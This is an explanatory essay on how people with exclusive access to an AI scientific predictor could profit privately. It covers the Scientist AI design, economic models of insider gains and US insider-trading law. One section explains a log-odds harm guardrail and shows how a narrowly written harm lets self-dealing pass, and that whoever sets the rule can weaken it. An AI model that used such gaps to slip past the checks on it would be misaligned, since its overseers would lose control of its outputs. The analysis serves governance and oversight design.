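# Self-dealing by those with exclusive access to a powerful scientific predictor

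## What a scientific predictor is and what counts as self-dealing

A scientific predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that returns probabilities for statements about the world and does not act on them. Its custodian is the public or private organisation that controls it and decides who may query it. A custodian whose predictor is better than anything outsiders have learns some things before everyone else, such as how a drug trial will probably end or which of ten thousand compounds is worth testing. People with access could use that knowledge to gain money or influence for themselves. Self-dealing means doing so from a position of trust, at the expense of those they are meant to serve.

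Nobody has yet built a predictor that answers hard questions across all of science, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed one in detail, called Scientist AI. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is developing it. LawZero (2026) announced in September 2026 that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. In *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, Soltys (2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Until such a system exists, most of the evidence about how its custodian would behave has to come from AI companies with unreleased models, drug regulators, statistical offices and central banks, all of which hold valuable information before the public does.

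### From a query to a probability

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available observations and weights them by plausibility. An inference machine uses the weighted theories to answer questions. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same query always gets the same answer. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio sums up the aim as an AI that provides probabilities for statements, given other statements.

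A query has two parts, a context x and a statement y. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write the answer as Q(y | x), the probability that the predictor Q assigns to y in the context x. Suppose x contains the published results of a drug's early trials and the design of its final trial, and y is the statement "the final trial succeeds". An answer of 0.10 means that the predictor gives the trial a 10% chance of success. The predictor is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and all the training data. The 10% is therefore an estimate, which can be off because the approximation is imperfect or because thin data or poor starting beliefs make the posterior itself inaccurate. If the predictor is well calibrated, about one in ten of the statements it gives a 10% chance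 will turn out true.

Two details of the design bear on private gain. First, the training data present most ordinary text as claims that somebody made. A press release praising the drug goes in as "the company stated that the drug works", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the drug does work, so the company's optimism about its own product does not pass directly into the answer. (The 2026 paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts but offers no finished algorithm.) Second, the system can return reasons along with the number, and these may be worth more than the 10% to someone planning a rival drug. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as that the dose is too low, and the predictor assigns probabilities to those as well.

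Between the predictor and the user stands a deployment layer, software that can release the answer, withhold it, or check it first against a guardrail. The guardrail puts a further question to the same predictor: how much more likely does a designated harm H become if the system releases this answer than if it stays silent? The comparison uses log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The system withholds the answer whenever

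log-odds of H if it releases − log-odds of H if it withholds ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose.

### The owner's interests

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in the outcomes that its predictions bring about. They try to achieve this by rewarding the predictor during training only for fitting a fixed body of data, and never for what happens after someone uses an answer. They want to avoid an AI that acquires its own goals and skews its answers to steer people towards them. If the method works, nothing in the training pushes the answer about the drug trial towards either side of a trade.

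A predictor's disinterest does not remove its user's conflicts of interest. An executive who owned shares in a drug company before the custodian trained its predictor still owns them afterwards. Disinterest arguably makes matters worse, because an insider can rely on an answer that isn't slanted to serve anyone's purposes. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its safety argument covers the predictor's own possible misalignment but not misuse "by humans who intentionally deploy an honest SAI Predictor in harmful ways" (SAI stands for Scientist AI).

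Bengio and colleagues had already observed in the 2025 paper that a system which only answers questions still changes the world, because its users act on what they learn. Users might, in their examples, exploit it to design bioweapons, write propaganda, or model voters in order to suppress an opposition. They proposed guardrails against such uses but stressed that technical solutions alone cannot mitigate any of these risks, and that legislation and treaties must play a part. Their examples do not include private enrichment, but the same reasoning applies to it.

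A guardrail that screens only for bioweapon attacks would not stop an insider from profiting from the drug trial prediction. If H is a bioweapon attack, releasing a probability about the trial leaves the chance of H where it was. The difference in log-odds is roughly zero, which is below any meaningful threshold, so the guardrail releases the answer. To catch the insider, the designers would have to write a different H, perhaps "a person with access profits privately from this answer before its publication", and tell the guardrail who is asking and what that person owns. The formalism allows this, since designers can state H in ordinary language and the context may include past queries. But the people who write H and set α work for the custodian, and Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of harm as a normative decision for humans, which they do not try to settle. A guardrail can therefore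 enforce a rule against self-dealing once somebody has adopted one, but it will be weakest against whoever has the authority to rewrite that rule. The predictor also has no memory, so a record of who asked what will exist only if the surrounding software keeps one.

Bengio told Fortune magazine that even a safe method could do damage "in the wrong hands for political reasons" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He said hard decisions lay ahead about whom to work with, how to share the work and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination". His concern is political power more than private wealth, and his answer is LawZero's board of directors. LawZero (2026) named six directors in January 2026, including Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a former justice of the California Supreme Court and Bengio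 himself. The directors and an advisory council are to oversee strategy and hold the organisation to its mission of developing AI as a global public good. Their priorities for the first year included fundraising, computing and a larger global presence.

The announcement contains no rules about what directors or staff may own or trade, but a press release is unlikely to include such rules, so their absence proves little either way. The nonprofit form, which LawZero chose for insulation from market and government pressures, helps somewhat because there are no shareholders pressing for profit from the predictor. But employees could still trade on its predictions for personal gain, and the board can act only on what it knows about.

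### Self-dealing and its neighbours

Self-dealing is using a position of trust to benefit oneself or one's associates in a way that harms those the position exists to serve. Associates include a spouse who places a trade or a friend who runs a fund. A person holds a position of trust when somebody (an employer, a donor, the public) relies on them to use their access to the predictor for a given purpose.

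The harm is the hardest part to identify. Suppose that a researcher at a custodian with a public mission learns that the trial will probably fail, and sells shares in the company. The buyers overpay, and they belong to the public that the custodian serves. There may be a second harm, less visible and possibly larger, because the researcher now has a reason to keep the forecast quiet for a while, and in the meantime patients keep enrolling in a trial that will probably fail. If the custodian is an ordinary company, its managers serve its own shareholders and owe much less to the strangers who bought the shares. The harm might then be damage to the custodian's reputation, or the loss of a profit that it could have made for itself.

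Self-dealing is a different wrong from stealing the model, which means copying the predictor's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and running them elsewhere without permission. A self-dealer already has permission to ask the predictor questions, so passwords and locked server rooms don't stop them.

Authorised commercial use does not count as self-dealing either. A custodian might sell forecasts to drug companies on published terms and put the revenue into its own budget. It makes money from the predictor without abusing anyone's trust. The sale could count as self-dealing if the director who negotiates the price also owns part of the company buying the forecasts.

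A conflict of interest is also different from self-dealing. An employee who owns shares in the drug company and may query the predictor about its trial has a conflict from the first day, whatever he does later. He has not self-dealt if he never asks, or if he asks because his job requires it and leaves his shares alone. The distinction is hard to see in a brokerage record, where a sale prompted by the predictor looks the same as a sale to pay for a new roof. That is a good reason for rules to address the conflict before anyone acts on it.

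### Who gains

It also matters who ends up with the benefit, since a safeguard that works against a junior engineer may do nothing about the founder.

In the simplest case, a staff member, such as an engineer with query access, asks the predictor about the trial one evening and sells shares the next morning. Her savings and credit limit her gain, unless she passes the answer to someone richer. Her employer has strong reason to catch her and controls the system she used.

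Leaders (founders, senior executives and directors) have more ways to gain. They can decide which questions the custodian asks, when it publishes the answers and which partners get access. They may also own stakes in companies that would profit from those decisions. A leader might never query the predictor and instead read a summary of its answers. The people who would investigate a leader often report to that leader.

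The institution itself can also gain, for example by trading from its own treasury. Whether this is self-dealing depends on what the institution owes, and to whom. An investment fund that builds a predictor with its investors' money and trades on the answers is doing its job. A nonprofit that accepts public money to develop AI as a public good, and then quietly trades on the answers, betrays its funders even if no individual profits. Large AI companies are harder to classify because they have to satisfy investors but also make public commitments about how they will use their technology.

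### Why the question is already practical

Exclusive access to powerful AI already exists, although a finished Scientist AI does not. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It quotes sources who say that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Staff at both companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some people see a solution in keeping the strongest systems inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. That would turn the companies' temporary lead over the public into a lasting one.

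The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, is an example of such a lead. An Anthropic mathematician proved it with an unreleased research version of the company's Claude model, so for some time, however short, only people inside the company knew the answer. A theorem about prime numbers affects few share prices, but the same lead on a finding about a drug or a battery could be worth a great deal.

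These companies are imperfect analogues. Their models are general-purpose systems that the same sources describe as hard to control, which is close to the opposite of a disinterested predictor. The Axios report is about safety and doesn't allege that anyone has profited privately from an unreleased model. But it does establish that the first condition for self-dealing is met, because a small group has much better answers than everyone else. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility extends to its own use of its models. That responsibility would cover self-dealing by staff or leaders.

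### The drug-trial example

A listed company has one important drug in its final trial. If the trial succeeds, each share will be worth $70. If it fails, each share will be worth $10. The market puts the chance of success at 50%, so, leaving aside interest and any reward that investors demand for bearing risk, the price today is

0.5 × $70 + 0.5 × $10 = $40.

An insider at the custodian queries the predictor, which gives success a probability of 10%. On that estimate the share is worth

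0.1 × $70 + 0.9 × $10 = $16.

The market is paying $24 too much for each share, and only people with access to the predictor know it. How much of the $24 an insider could pocket depends on how many shares she can sell before the price moves, and she will still be wrong about one time in ten. She could use the answer in five ways:

1. She could trade, borrowing shares and selling them at $40 in the hope of buying them back for $10 after the trial fails, which may or may not be lawful depending on what she owes and to whom.
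2. She could bet against the trial on a prediction market, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens.
3. She could ask why the drug will probably fail, query the predictor about altered versions of the molecule until one looks promising, and patent that one.
4. She could found or invest in a startup with a rival treatment, before other investors learn that the leading candidate is in trouble.
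5. She could pass the forecast to a politician whose health plans depend on the drug, and collect a favour later.

Some of these uses are more urgent than others. The short sale and the bet depend on foreknowledge, which means knowing early what everyone will learn later, so the advantage disappears when the company publishes its results. The patent depends on discovery, which means learning something that would stay hidden unless someone looked for it. A better molecule could stay unknown for decades, so the insider can take her time as long as nobody else gets a predictor as good as hers.

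## How much exclusive foresight is worth

In the drug-trial example, each share is overpriced by $24. Economists have estimated how much of such a gap an insider can collect from one trade and how fast her wealth could grow over many trades. They have also asked whether anyone else gains from what she knows.

### Who pays for foreknowledge

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge from discovery in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He gave tomorrow's weather as an example of foreknowledge and the properties of a material as an example of discovery.

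Hirshleifer showed that foreknowledge can make its holder rich without increasing total output. In his model, everyone starts with claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade these claims for today's corn. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5.

Now one person learns privately that the year will be good. She sells her 80 bad-year claims, which she knows are worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. With those 40 units she buys 133 more good-year claims, so she ends up with 333 units instead of 200. No extra corn has grown, so her 133 extra units come out of other people's harvests. If everyone had heard the news at once, prices would have shifted and each person would have kept what they started with. A community that only trades should therefore pay nothing for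 such news.

The result changes once people can also produce things. If news of a good year were public, everyone could direct their investment towards it, which would be a real gain. But someone who alone has the news has no reason to change her own investment, because she can still sell the claims that will soon be worthless at the old price.

In the drug trial, too, the insider's trade only moves money from the buyers to her, whereas publishing the forecast could produce a real gain, since the company might spend its money on a better compound. Hirshleifer noticed that a speculator also has a motive to publish, but only after she has placed her bet, because she profits when other people learn what she knows. A leader who sets the publication date could time it to suit her own trade.

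In *The Value of Information in Impersonal and Personal Markets*, Jaffe and Rubinstein accepted much of this but objected to one part. They argued that spreading information someone already holds has social value even in a community that only trades, and that producing new private information can do harm even if it costs nothing. On their account, a custodian that has already made a forecast does some good by releasing it.

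They also found that private information is worth less, and sometimes nothing, in markets where the traders know something about one another. For a related reason, an insider benefits from trading on a stock exchange, which hides the seller's identity. If a custodian with a famous predictor directly offered a pension fund a million shares in the drug company, the fund would wonder what the custodian knew and would probably decline.

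Selling the information may pay even better than trading on it. Jaffe and Rubinstein concluded that it does wherever a market for information works efficiently. Hirshleifer pointed out that anyone can claim to know the future, which makes such information hard to sell. A custodian with a long public record of calibrated forecasts could probably overcome this problem.

### Profiting from a discovery without a patent

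Discoveries also create foreknowledge, because whoever makes one knows before others which prices it will move. Hirshleifer's example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and then spent years and a good deal of money trying to enforce the patent, largely without success. Whitney was also the first person able to foresee how the gin would affect the price of cotton, the value of slaves and cotton-growing land, and the business of warehouses and shippers. He could have speculated on all of these, though apparently he did not.

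Hirshleifer separates an invention's technological effects (improvements in what people can produce) from its pecuniary effects (shifts in wealth as prices change). The two need not be similar in size. A small improvement in locomotives might lead planners to choose a different route for a railway, which would drastically change land values along both routes. So a custodian's staff might make more from a modest finding than from a brilliant one if the modest finding moves more prices.

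But Hirshleifer also listed reasons why an inventor might not profit much. One is a lack of money to speculate with. Another is that prices also depend on things other than the invention. Whitney could not be sure that cotton would get cheaper, because the gin was only one of many influences on its price. The drug-trial example is unusually favourable to an insider in this respect, since one result decides almost all of the company's value.

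### What one trade earns

Hirshleifer assumed that a single trader has a negligible effect on prices. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, dropped that assumption in a model with three kinds of traders. An insider knows what the share is worth. Uninformed traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Market makers set the price and take the other side of the orders, but they see only the total, so they cannot tell the insider's order from the rest.

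Call the starting price p₀, the insider's estimate of the value v, her order x and the uninformed orders u, with negative numbers for sales. The standard deviation of v, as the market makers see it before trading, is σᵥ, and that of u is σᵤ. Both v and u follow normal distributions, and u averages zero. Suppose the market makers move the price in proportion to total orders:

price = p₀ + λ(x + u).

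The number λ measures price impact, and its inverse, 1/λ, is market depth. The insider expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest when x = β(v − p₀), where β = 1/(2λ).

Competition forces the market makers to set the price equal to the expected value of the share, given the total orders they see. With normal distributions this requires

λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²).

Putting β = 1/(2λ) into this equation and solving gives λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ). The insider's expected profit for a given v is (v − p₀)²/(4λ), and its average over all values of v is

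expected profit = ½ × σᵤ × σᵥ.

In the drug-trial example, the share is worth $10 or $70 with equal probability, so its value has a standard deviation of $30. If uninformed orders have a standard deviation of one million shares, an insider with perfect foresight expects to earn ½ × 1,000,000 × $30 = $15 million.

If a calibrated predictor answers 10% half the time and 90% the other half, the share's expected value is $16 or $64. These estimates have a standard deviation of $24, and her expected profit is $12 million. When the answer is 10%, she sells a million shares, and the price falls on average from $40 to $28. She gains $12 on each share, half the $24 difference between the original price and her estimate. Although the predictor is wrong one time in ten, she earns 80% of what she would with perfect foresight. With a much weaker predictor, which answers only 40% or 60%, she would earn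 $3 million.

These figures are approximate, because a share with only two possible values does not follow a normal distribution. In the exact version, the insider would generally have to randomise her orders to stop the market makers from working out what she knows. The model also leaves out fees and the cost of borrowing shares.

The insider's profit comes from the uninformed traders, since the market makers break even on average. Their trades also hide hers, which Kyle calls camouflage. If they trade twice as much, the insider can trade twice as much at the same prices, and her profit doubles. The same knowledge is therefore worth far more when it concerns a heavily traded company than when it concerns a small biotech firm whose shares seldom change hands.

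If the insider can trade continuously and spread her orders out, her expected profit is exactly twice as large as in the single auction, or $24 million with the 10%-or-90% predictor. She earns more even though all of her private information has entered the price by the end of trading, compared with half (measured as variance) in the single auction.

A second insider cuts her expected profit by more than half. If N people hold the same estimate and trade independently in the single auction, the same algebra gives each of them an expected profit of σᵤσᵥ / (√N × (N + 1)). Each expects about $5.7 million with two insiders and about $0.7 million with ten, compared with $12 million for one insider alone. An insider therefore has a strong financial reason to keep colleagues away from the predictor, and a custodian has the same reason to keep it from competitors.

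### How fast a fortune could grow

Kyle's formula covers one opportunity. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a long series of them. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports baseball results before the bookmakers hear them, though some of the reports are wrong. A gambler who stakes everything each time maximises the average outcome but will eventually go broke, so Kelly looked for the stakes that make wealth grow fastest in the long run.

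If the bookmaker takes no cut, the answer is to divide all one's money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds. Wealth then grows at the rate

G = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the probability of an outcome, q is the probability implied by the odds, and the sum runs over all outcomes. (Kelly used logarithms to base two, which changes only the unit.)

Selling one share short at $40 is an even-money bet of $30, since the seller gains $30 if the trial fails and loses $30 if it succeeds. The predictor gives success a probability of 0.1 and the market gives it 0.5, so

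G = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.368.

The insider puts 90% of her money on failure and 10% on success. The two bets partly cancel, so she effectively stakes 80% on failure. Her wealth is multiplied by 1.8 if the trial fails and by 0.2 if it succeeds. Over many such bets, it grows by a factor of about 1.44 per bet, or about 40 over ten independent bets, ignoring any effect of her trades on the price.

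She ends with forty times her money if nine of the ten forecasts come true and 4.4 times if eight do, but she loses half of it if only seven do. Even with a perfectly calibrated predictor, seven or fewer come true in about one in fourteen such series. If she staked everything on each trial, she would have a 65% chance of being broke by the end.

All of this assumes that the 10% is right. If the insider always stakes as though the chance of success were 10% when it is really r, Kelly's formula gives her a growth rate of r × ln(0.2) + (1 − r) × ln(1.8). This falls to zero when r is about 27%, even though the predictor still picks the right side 73% of the time.

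| True chance of success | Typical wealth after ten bets, staking for 10% | Typical wealth after ten bets, staking for the true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 times | 40 times |
| 20% | 4.4 times | 6.9 times |
| 30% | 0.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 40% | 0.05 times | 1.2 times |

A cautious insider can protect herself by betting less. If she stakes 40% of her wealth instead of 80%, ten bets multiply it by about 12 when the 10% estimate is right and by 2.3 when the true chance is 30%. In Kyle's market, an insider who relies on the same estimate when the true chance is 30% and sells a million shares at an average of $28 gains nothing, because the shares are worth $28.

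Market depth also soon limits the exponential growth from Kelly betting. An insider who starts with $1 million would have about $19 million after eight bets. Her next bet under Kelly's rule would earn about $12 million on average, which is the most she can expect from a single auction in Kyle's model, however rich she is. After that, her wealth would grow by at most about $12 million per trial on average, so reaching a billion dollars would take more than eighty trials of this size. Trading profits would have to come from many deep markets at once to noticeably increase a custodian's share of world wealth.

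### Turning knowledge of events into knowledge of prices

Unlike the insider in the drug-trial example, real traders seldom know exactly how a piece of news will affect a share price. *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), by the investment firm Elm Wealth, describes an experiment the firm ran in November 2023 to test how much this matters. It gave 118 young adults trained in finance $50 each and showed them a newspaper's front page in advance. They could trade the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and 30-year US government bonds.

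The participants gained 3.2% on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from breaking even, according to a summary by PWL Capital (2024). About 45% lost money and 16% went bust. They picked the right direction in only 51.5% of trades, and they borrowed more for bets on shares, where they did worse, than for bets on bonds. Roughly 1,500 members of the public who played online had a median loss of 30%.

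Knowing the news early is worth little to someone who cannot tell what the market already expects or how much to stake. But the experiment probably understates what a custodian's staff could do. They could ask the predictor about the price reaction as well as the event, and choose only questions where its answer differs sharply from the market's.

The advantage also lasts only until rivals have something similar. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the Redwood Research blog, Buck and Anders guess that working inside a frontier AI company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Their estimate concerns knowledge relevant to AI safety, not trading. They note that the lead has sometimes been longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. They expect competition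 to shorten these leads for now, but think the leads could lengthen again if one company's AI speeds up its own research and leaves competitors behind.

In ordinary finance, trading edges may be getting shorter-lived. The headline of a July 2026 Bloomberg article, listed in Elm Wealth's *Elm in the Press*, suggests that the AI race may cut the life of an edge from seven years to 18 months. If everyone's models improve together, a custodian has to keep its predictor ahead of the others to keep earning from it.

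### The Medallion fund

The Medallion fund, a hedge fund run by Renaissance Technologies, is the nearest thing to a long-run record of a privately kept predictor. It forecasts short-term price movements, not scientific results, so it is comparable only as a case of trading on foreknowledge. Using figures from a book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, Whyte (2020) reports in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* that before fees, the fund returned an average of 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year.

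Medallion seems to have achieved this with a very small advantage in each trade. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right 50.75% of the time. Under Kelly's formula, someone who is right that often on independent even-money bets gains only about 0.011% per bet and would need about 4,500 bets a year to reach 66%. A single bet on the drug-trial forecast offers as much growth as about 3,300 of these. The comparison is crude because real trades overlap and cost money, but it explains why a predictor far better than the market on a few dozen questions a year could be extremely valuable.

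The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Renaissance Technologies' Medallion Fund at the start of 1988 would have grown to almost $399 million by the end of 2018. An investor who correctly predicted every month whether shares would beat Treasury bills, and switched between them accordingly, would have turned the same $100 into only $331,288. Medallion earned far more than this perfect market timer by using borrowed money to trade on slight predictive advantages across thousands of investments.

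Nobody could have left $100 in Medallion to grow like that. Renaissance has kept the fund closed to outside capital since 1993 and appears to pay out most of its profits. Between 2010 and 2018 the fund returned more than 29% after fees every year, yet its assets stayed at about $10 billion. The finance professor Campbell Harvey told Whyte that profitability falls when a fund puts more money into the same strategies. Market depth thus limits profits in practice, as it does in Kyle's model, but the owners still make billions of dollars a year.

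Only employees and a few other people connected with Renaissance can invest in its Medallion Fund, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund’s Success*. Outsiders can buy into other Renaissance funds, which have done far worse. In 2018 two of them gained 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion gained 76%. Restricting access to Medallion isn't self-dealing, because Renaissance never promised the public access to its best models.

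Harvey also credits low staff turnover, since people who leave take ideas with them. A private fund's profits allow high pay, which helps keep staff from leaving and so helps protect the secret behind the profits.

### Borrowed money and bad timing

Borrowing lets an insider with little capital place a larger bet, but it also means she can lose money even if the forecast comes true. Suppose she has $1 million and sells about 67,000 drug company shares short at $40, two and a half times the position size given by Kelly's rule. If a rumour of success lifts the price to $55 before the trial results are released, she has lost $15 a share, which is everything she has. Her broker will demand more collateral well before that. If she cannot provide it, the broker will close her position at a loss, even though the trial may later fail as predicted.

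The hedge fund Situational Awareness went through something similar in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner founded it to invest in companies that stood to benefit from AI, and it grew from about $1.5 billion to more than $45 billion in roughly a year. It had borrowed about $3 for every $1 of its own capital, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*. At that ratio, a fund loses two thirds of its capital if its positions fall by about 17%.

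The fund had bought shares in makers of chips and AI infrastructure and bet against software companies, so both bets depended on the same view of AI. At the end of June, more than half of its US stock portfolio was in SanDisk and Micron, which make memory chips. In mid-July, cheaper open-source models from China unsettled investors in AI, and over the month SanDisk's shares fell 47% and Micron's fell 29%.

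Banks then asked for more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet their demands, which pushed prices down further. He compared the result to a bank run in a letter to investors quoted by Fortune (2026). Rival traders had studied his holdings and could infer that he was in trouble. The Next Web reports that four of the stocks he owned fell between 9% and 24% in four days, while several he had bet against rose. On 30 July the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public portfolio at around 10% below market prices.

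The fund lost about 67% in July. It was betting on a long-term thesis about AI, and the month's events didn't settle whether the thesis was right, but the banks wanted collateral that week. A trader with a scientific predictor would face the same demand from banks and would find it hard to reassure them without revealing the forecast.

Despite the loss, the fund was still up 88.5% after fees for the year to the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Borrowing had enlarged its earlier gains. Aschenbrenner told investors that the firm would now put more emphasis on avoiding catastrophic losses.

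## Trading shares on the predictor's outputs

When the insider in the drug-trial example sells shares at $40 that she thinks are worth $16, she takes money from buyers who know less than she does. In the United States, that alone breaks no law. Axelrod and Engelmyer note in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* that no federal statute expressly bans insider trading. Judges have built the ban out of general rules against fraud, mainly Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under it. This kind of fraud requires deception, so trading on a predictor's answers violates these rules only if the trader deceives someone. A custodian that trades on its own predictor may be deceiving nobody.

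### No general duty to share knowledge

In the mid-1970s Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York firm that printed takeover documents. The bidders left the companies' names blank or used false ones until the night of the final printing, but Chiarella worked out the targets from other details, bought their shares and sold them after the announcements. He made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. The jury convicted him after the trial judge told them they could do so for keeping the takeovers secret from the people who sold him the shares.

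The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). The majority held that silence is fraud only if the trader has a duty to speak, and that this duty comes from a relationship of trust. Chiarella was a stranger to the sellers, so he had no such duty to them. The majority refused to require everyone in the market to give up trades based on material nonpublic information, and noted that Congress had never required buyers and sellers to be equally well informed. Congress even let a bidder buy 5% of its target before revealing its plans.

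Justice Blackmun, in dissent, would have banned people from exploiting a "structural informational advantage" in the market by trading on confidential information that others cannot lawfully get. His standard might well have covered a custodian with the only good predictor, but the majority expressly rejected it. Chief Justice Burger also dissented, on narrower grounds. He defended the ordinary rule that traders may keep what they know to themselves, because it rewards hard work, careful analysis and "astute forecasting", and wanted an exception only for people who get their information unlawfully. An organisation that builds a better forecasting machine fits Burger's description of someone the rule should protect, but an employee who takes its answers without permission does not.

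Under the classical theory of insider trading, directors, officers and other employees owe a duty to their company's shareholders, so they must either disclose what they know or refrain from trading in its shares. The duty extends to outside lawyers, accountants and consultants while they work for the company. In the drug-trial example, it binds the drug company's staff, and it would bind the custodian's staff if the drug company had hired them as advisers. It would also bind executives of a listed AI company who asked its predictor about the company's prospects and then traded its shares. But an insider at a custodian with no connection to the drug company, like Chiarella, owes no such duty to the people she trades with.

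### The duty to the source

In 1988 the British company Grand Metropolitan hired the Minneapolis law firm Dorsey & Whitney to help with a possible bid for Pillsbury, a food company. James O'Hagan, a partner in the firm, did no work on the bid, but he bought Pillsbury options and about 5,000 shares at just under $39 each. The price rose to nearly $60 when Grand Metropolitan announced its offer, and O'Hagan made more than $4.3 million. He was not an insider at Pillsbury, so prosecutors could not use the classical theory.

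They relied instead on the misappropriation theory, which the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). Under this theory, a person commits fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. O'Hagan had deceived his firm and its client, who trusted him to keep the bid secret. The person defrauded did not have to be the other party to the trade, although the majority thought that such trading also harms other investors.

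The wrong lies in deceiving the source, so a trader who tells the source about the planned trades does not commit it. If O'Hagan had told both the firm and the client that he was going to trade, he would not have broken Section 10(b), though he might still have been liable under state law for disloyalty. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this to a trader who has the source's authorisation. It admitted that such trading could affect the market in the same way as secret trading, but said that the statute covers only deception. In another footnote, it added that someone who owes a duty to two parties, such as a law firm and its client, may still be liable after telling just one of them.

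The exception for authorised trading rarely matters to a law firm, because its secrets come from clients who would nearly always object. An organisation with a predictor produces its secrets in-house, so the source of the information can also be the party that most wants to trade on it.

### Forecasts made from public data

If the predictor has read only published papers, trial registries and company filings, it isn't obvious that its 10% answer counts as inside information. In July 2026, Michael, Griswold and colleagues wrote in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* that no reported case had yet dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove notes in *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* that a model can generate the economic equivalent of inside knowledge without having received any.

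The closest precedent is the case of R. Foster Winans, who helped write "Heard on the Street", a *Wall Street Journal* column that often moved the prices of the shares it discussed. In 1983 and early 1984 he told two stockbrokers about upcoming columns, usually the day before publication. The group traded ahead of about 27 columns and made nearly $690,000 after losses. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1986), a draft opinion written when the Supreme Court first considered the case, a justice observed that the columns consisted of public information, so Winans gave away only the publication schedule.

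Winans's convictions nevertheless stood. In *United States v. Carpenter* (1986), the Second Circuit held that he had defrauded his employer, whose staff manual classed news material as company property that employees had to keep confidential. The court accepted that traders may gain an advantage through skill, foresight and industry, but not by taking an employer's secrets. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court divided evenly on securities fraud, which left those convictions in place, and unanimously upheld the mail and wire fraud convictions. It held that the newspaper had a property right to the exclusive use of its columns before publication, and that Winans had violated this right even if the newspaper lost no money.

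A custodian could make the same argument about its predictor's outputs. It paid for the training and computing, the answers are valuable while they stay secret, and it can tell staff in writing that they are confidential. Public inputs did not protect Winans, so they probably wouldn't protect the custodian's staff. Winans's friends needed the newspaper to publish, because publication moved the price, whereas a trade on the drug-trial forecast makes money when the trial ends, even if the custodian never releases the forecast. But neither the newspaper's property right nor an employee's duty to her employer depends on publication moving prices.

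The main counter-argument is the mosaic theory. Analysts have long combined public facts with nonpublic information that is unimportant on its own, such as satellite images of car parks. They may trade on their conclusions, however valuable, if no single piece of information is both material and nonpublic. A scientific predictor would draw such conclusions better than any analyst, and it would be odd if conclusions from public papers became illegal to use once they were good enough.

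The mosaic theory is a strong defence for whoever made the mosaic or had permission to use it. It is a much weaker defence for an employee who takes a finished mosaic from her employer, because that single item is both material and nonpublic. Similarly, a broker who stole a rival's unpublished research report could hardly defend himself by showing that the rival had worked from public sources. Axelrod and Engelmyer note that several well-known defendants, including the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, have tried the mosaic defence without success. So the same forecast can probably be inside information for the custodian's staff and ordinary research for the custodian.

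### The secret ore body

In November 1963, geologists at the Texas Gulf Sulphur Company drilled a first hole near Timmins, Ontario. The core contained about 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc over 599 feet. Expert witnesses who later testified for the company had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole. The company's president ordered the exploration group to keep the result secret, even from other officers and directors. The crew hid the hole and deliberately drilled a barren core elsewhere. The company then spent the winter buying rights to the surrounding land. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*, the deposit was reportedly worth $2 billion.

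Meanwhile some of those who knew bought shares and told others, who also bought. Before the first hole, these people owned 1,135 shares between them and no call options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). By the end of March 1964 they had 8,235 shares and options on another 12,300. The share price rose from about $17 when drilling began to about $36 on 16 April, the day of the official announcement, and to $58 a month later.

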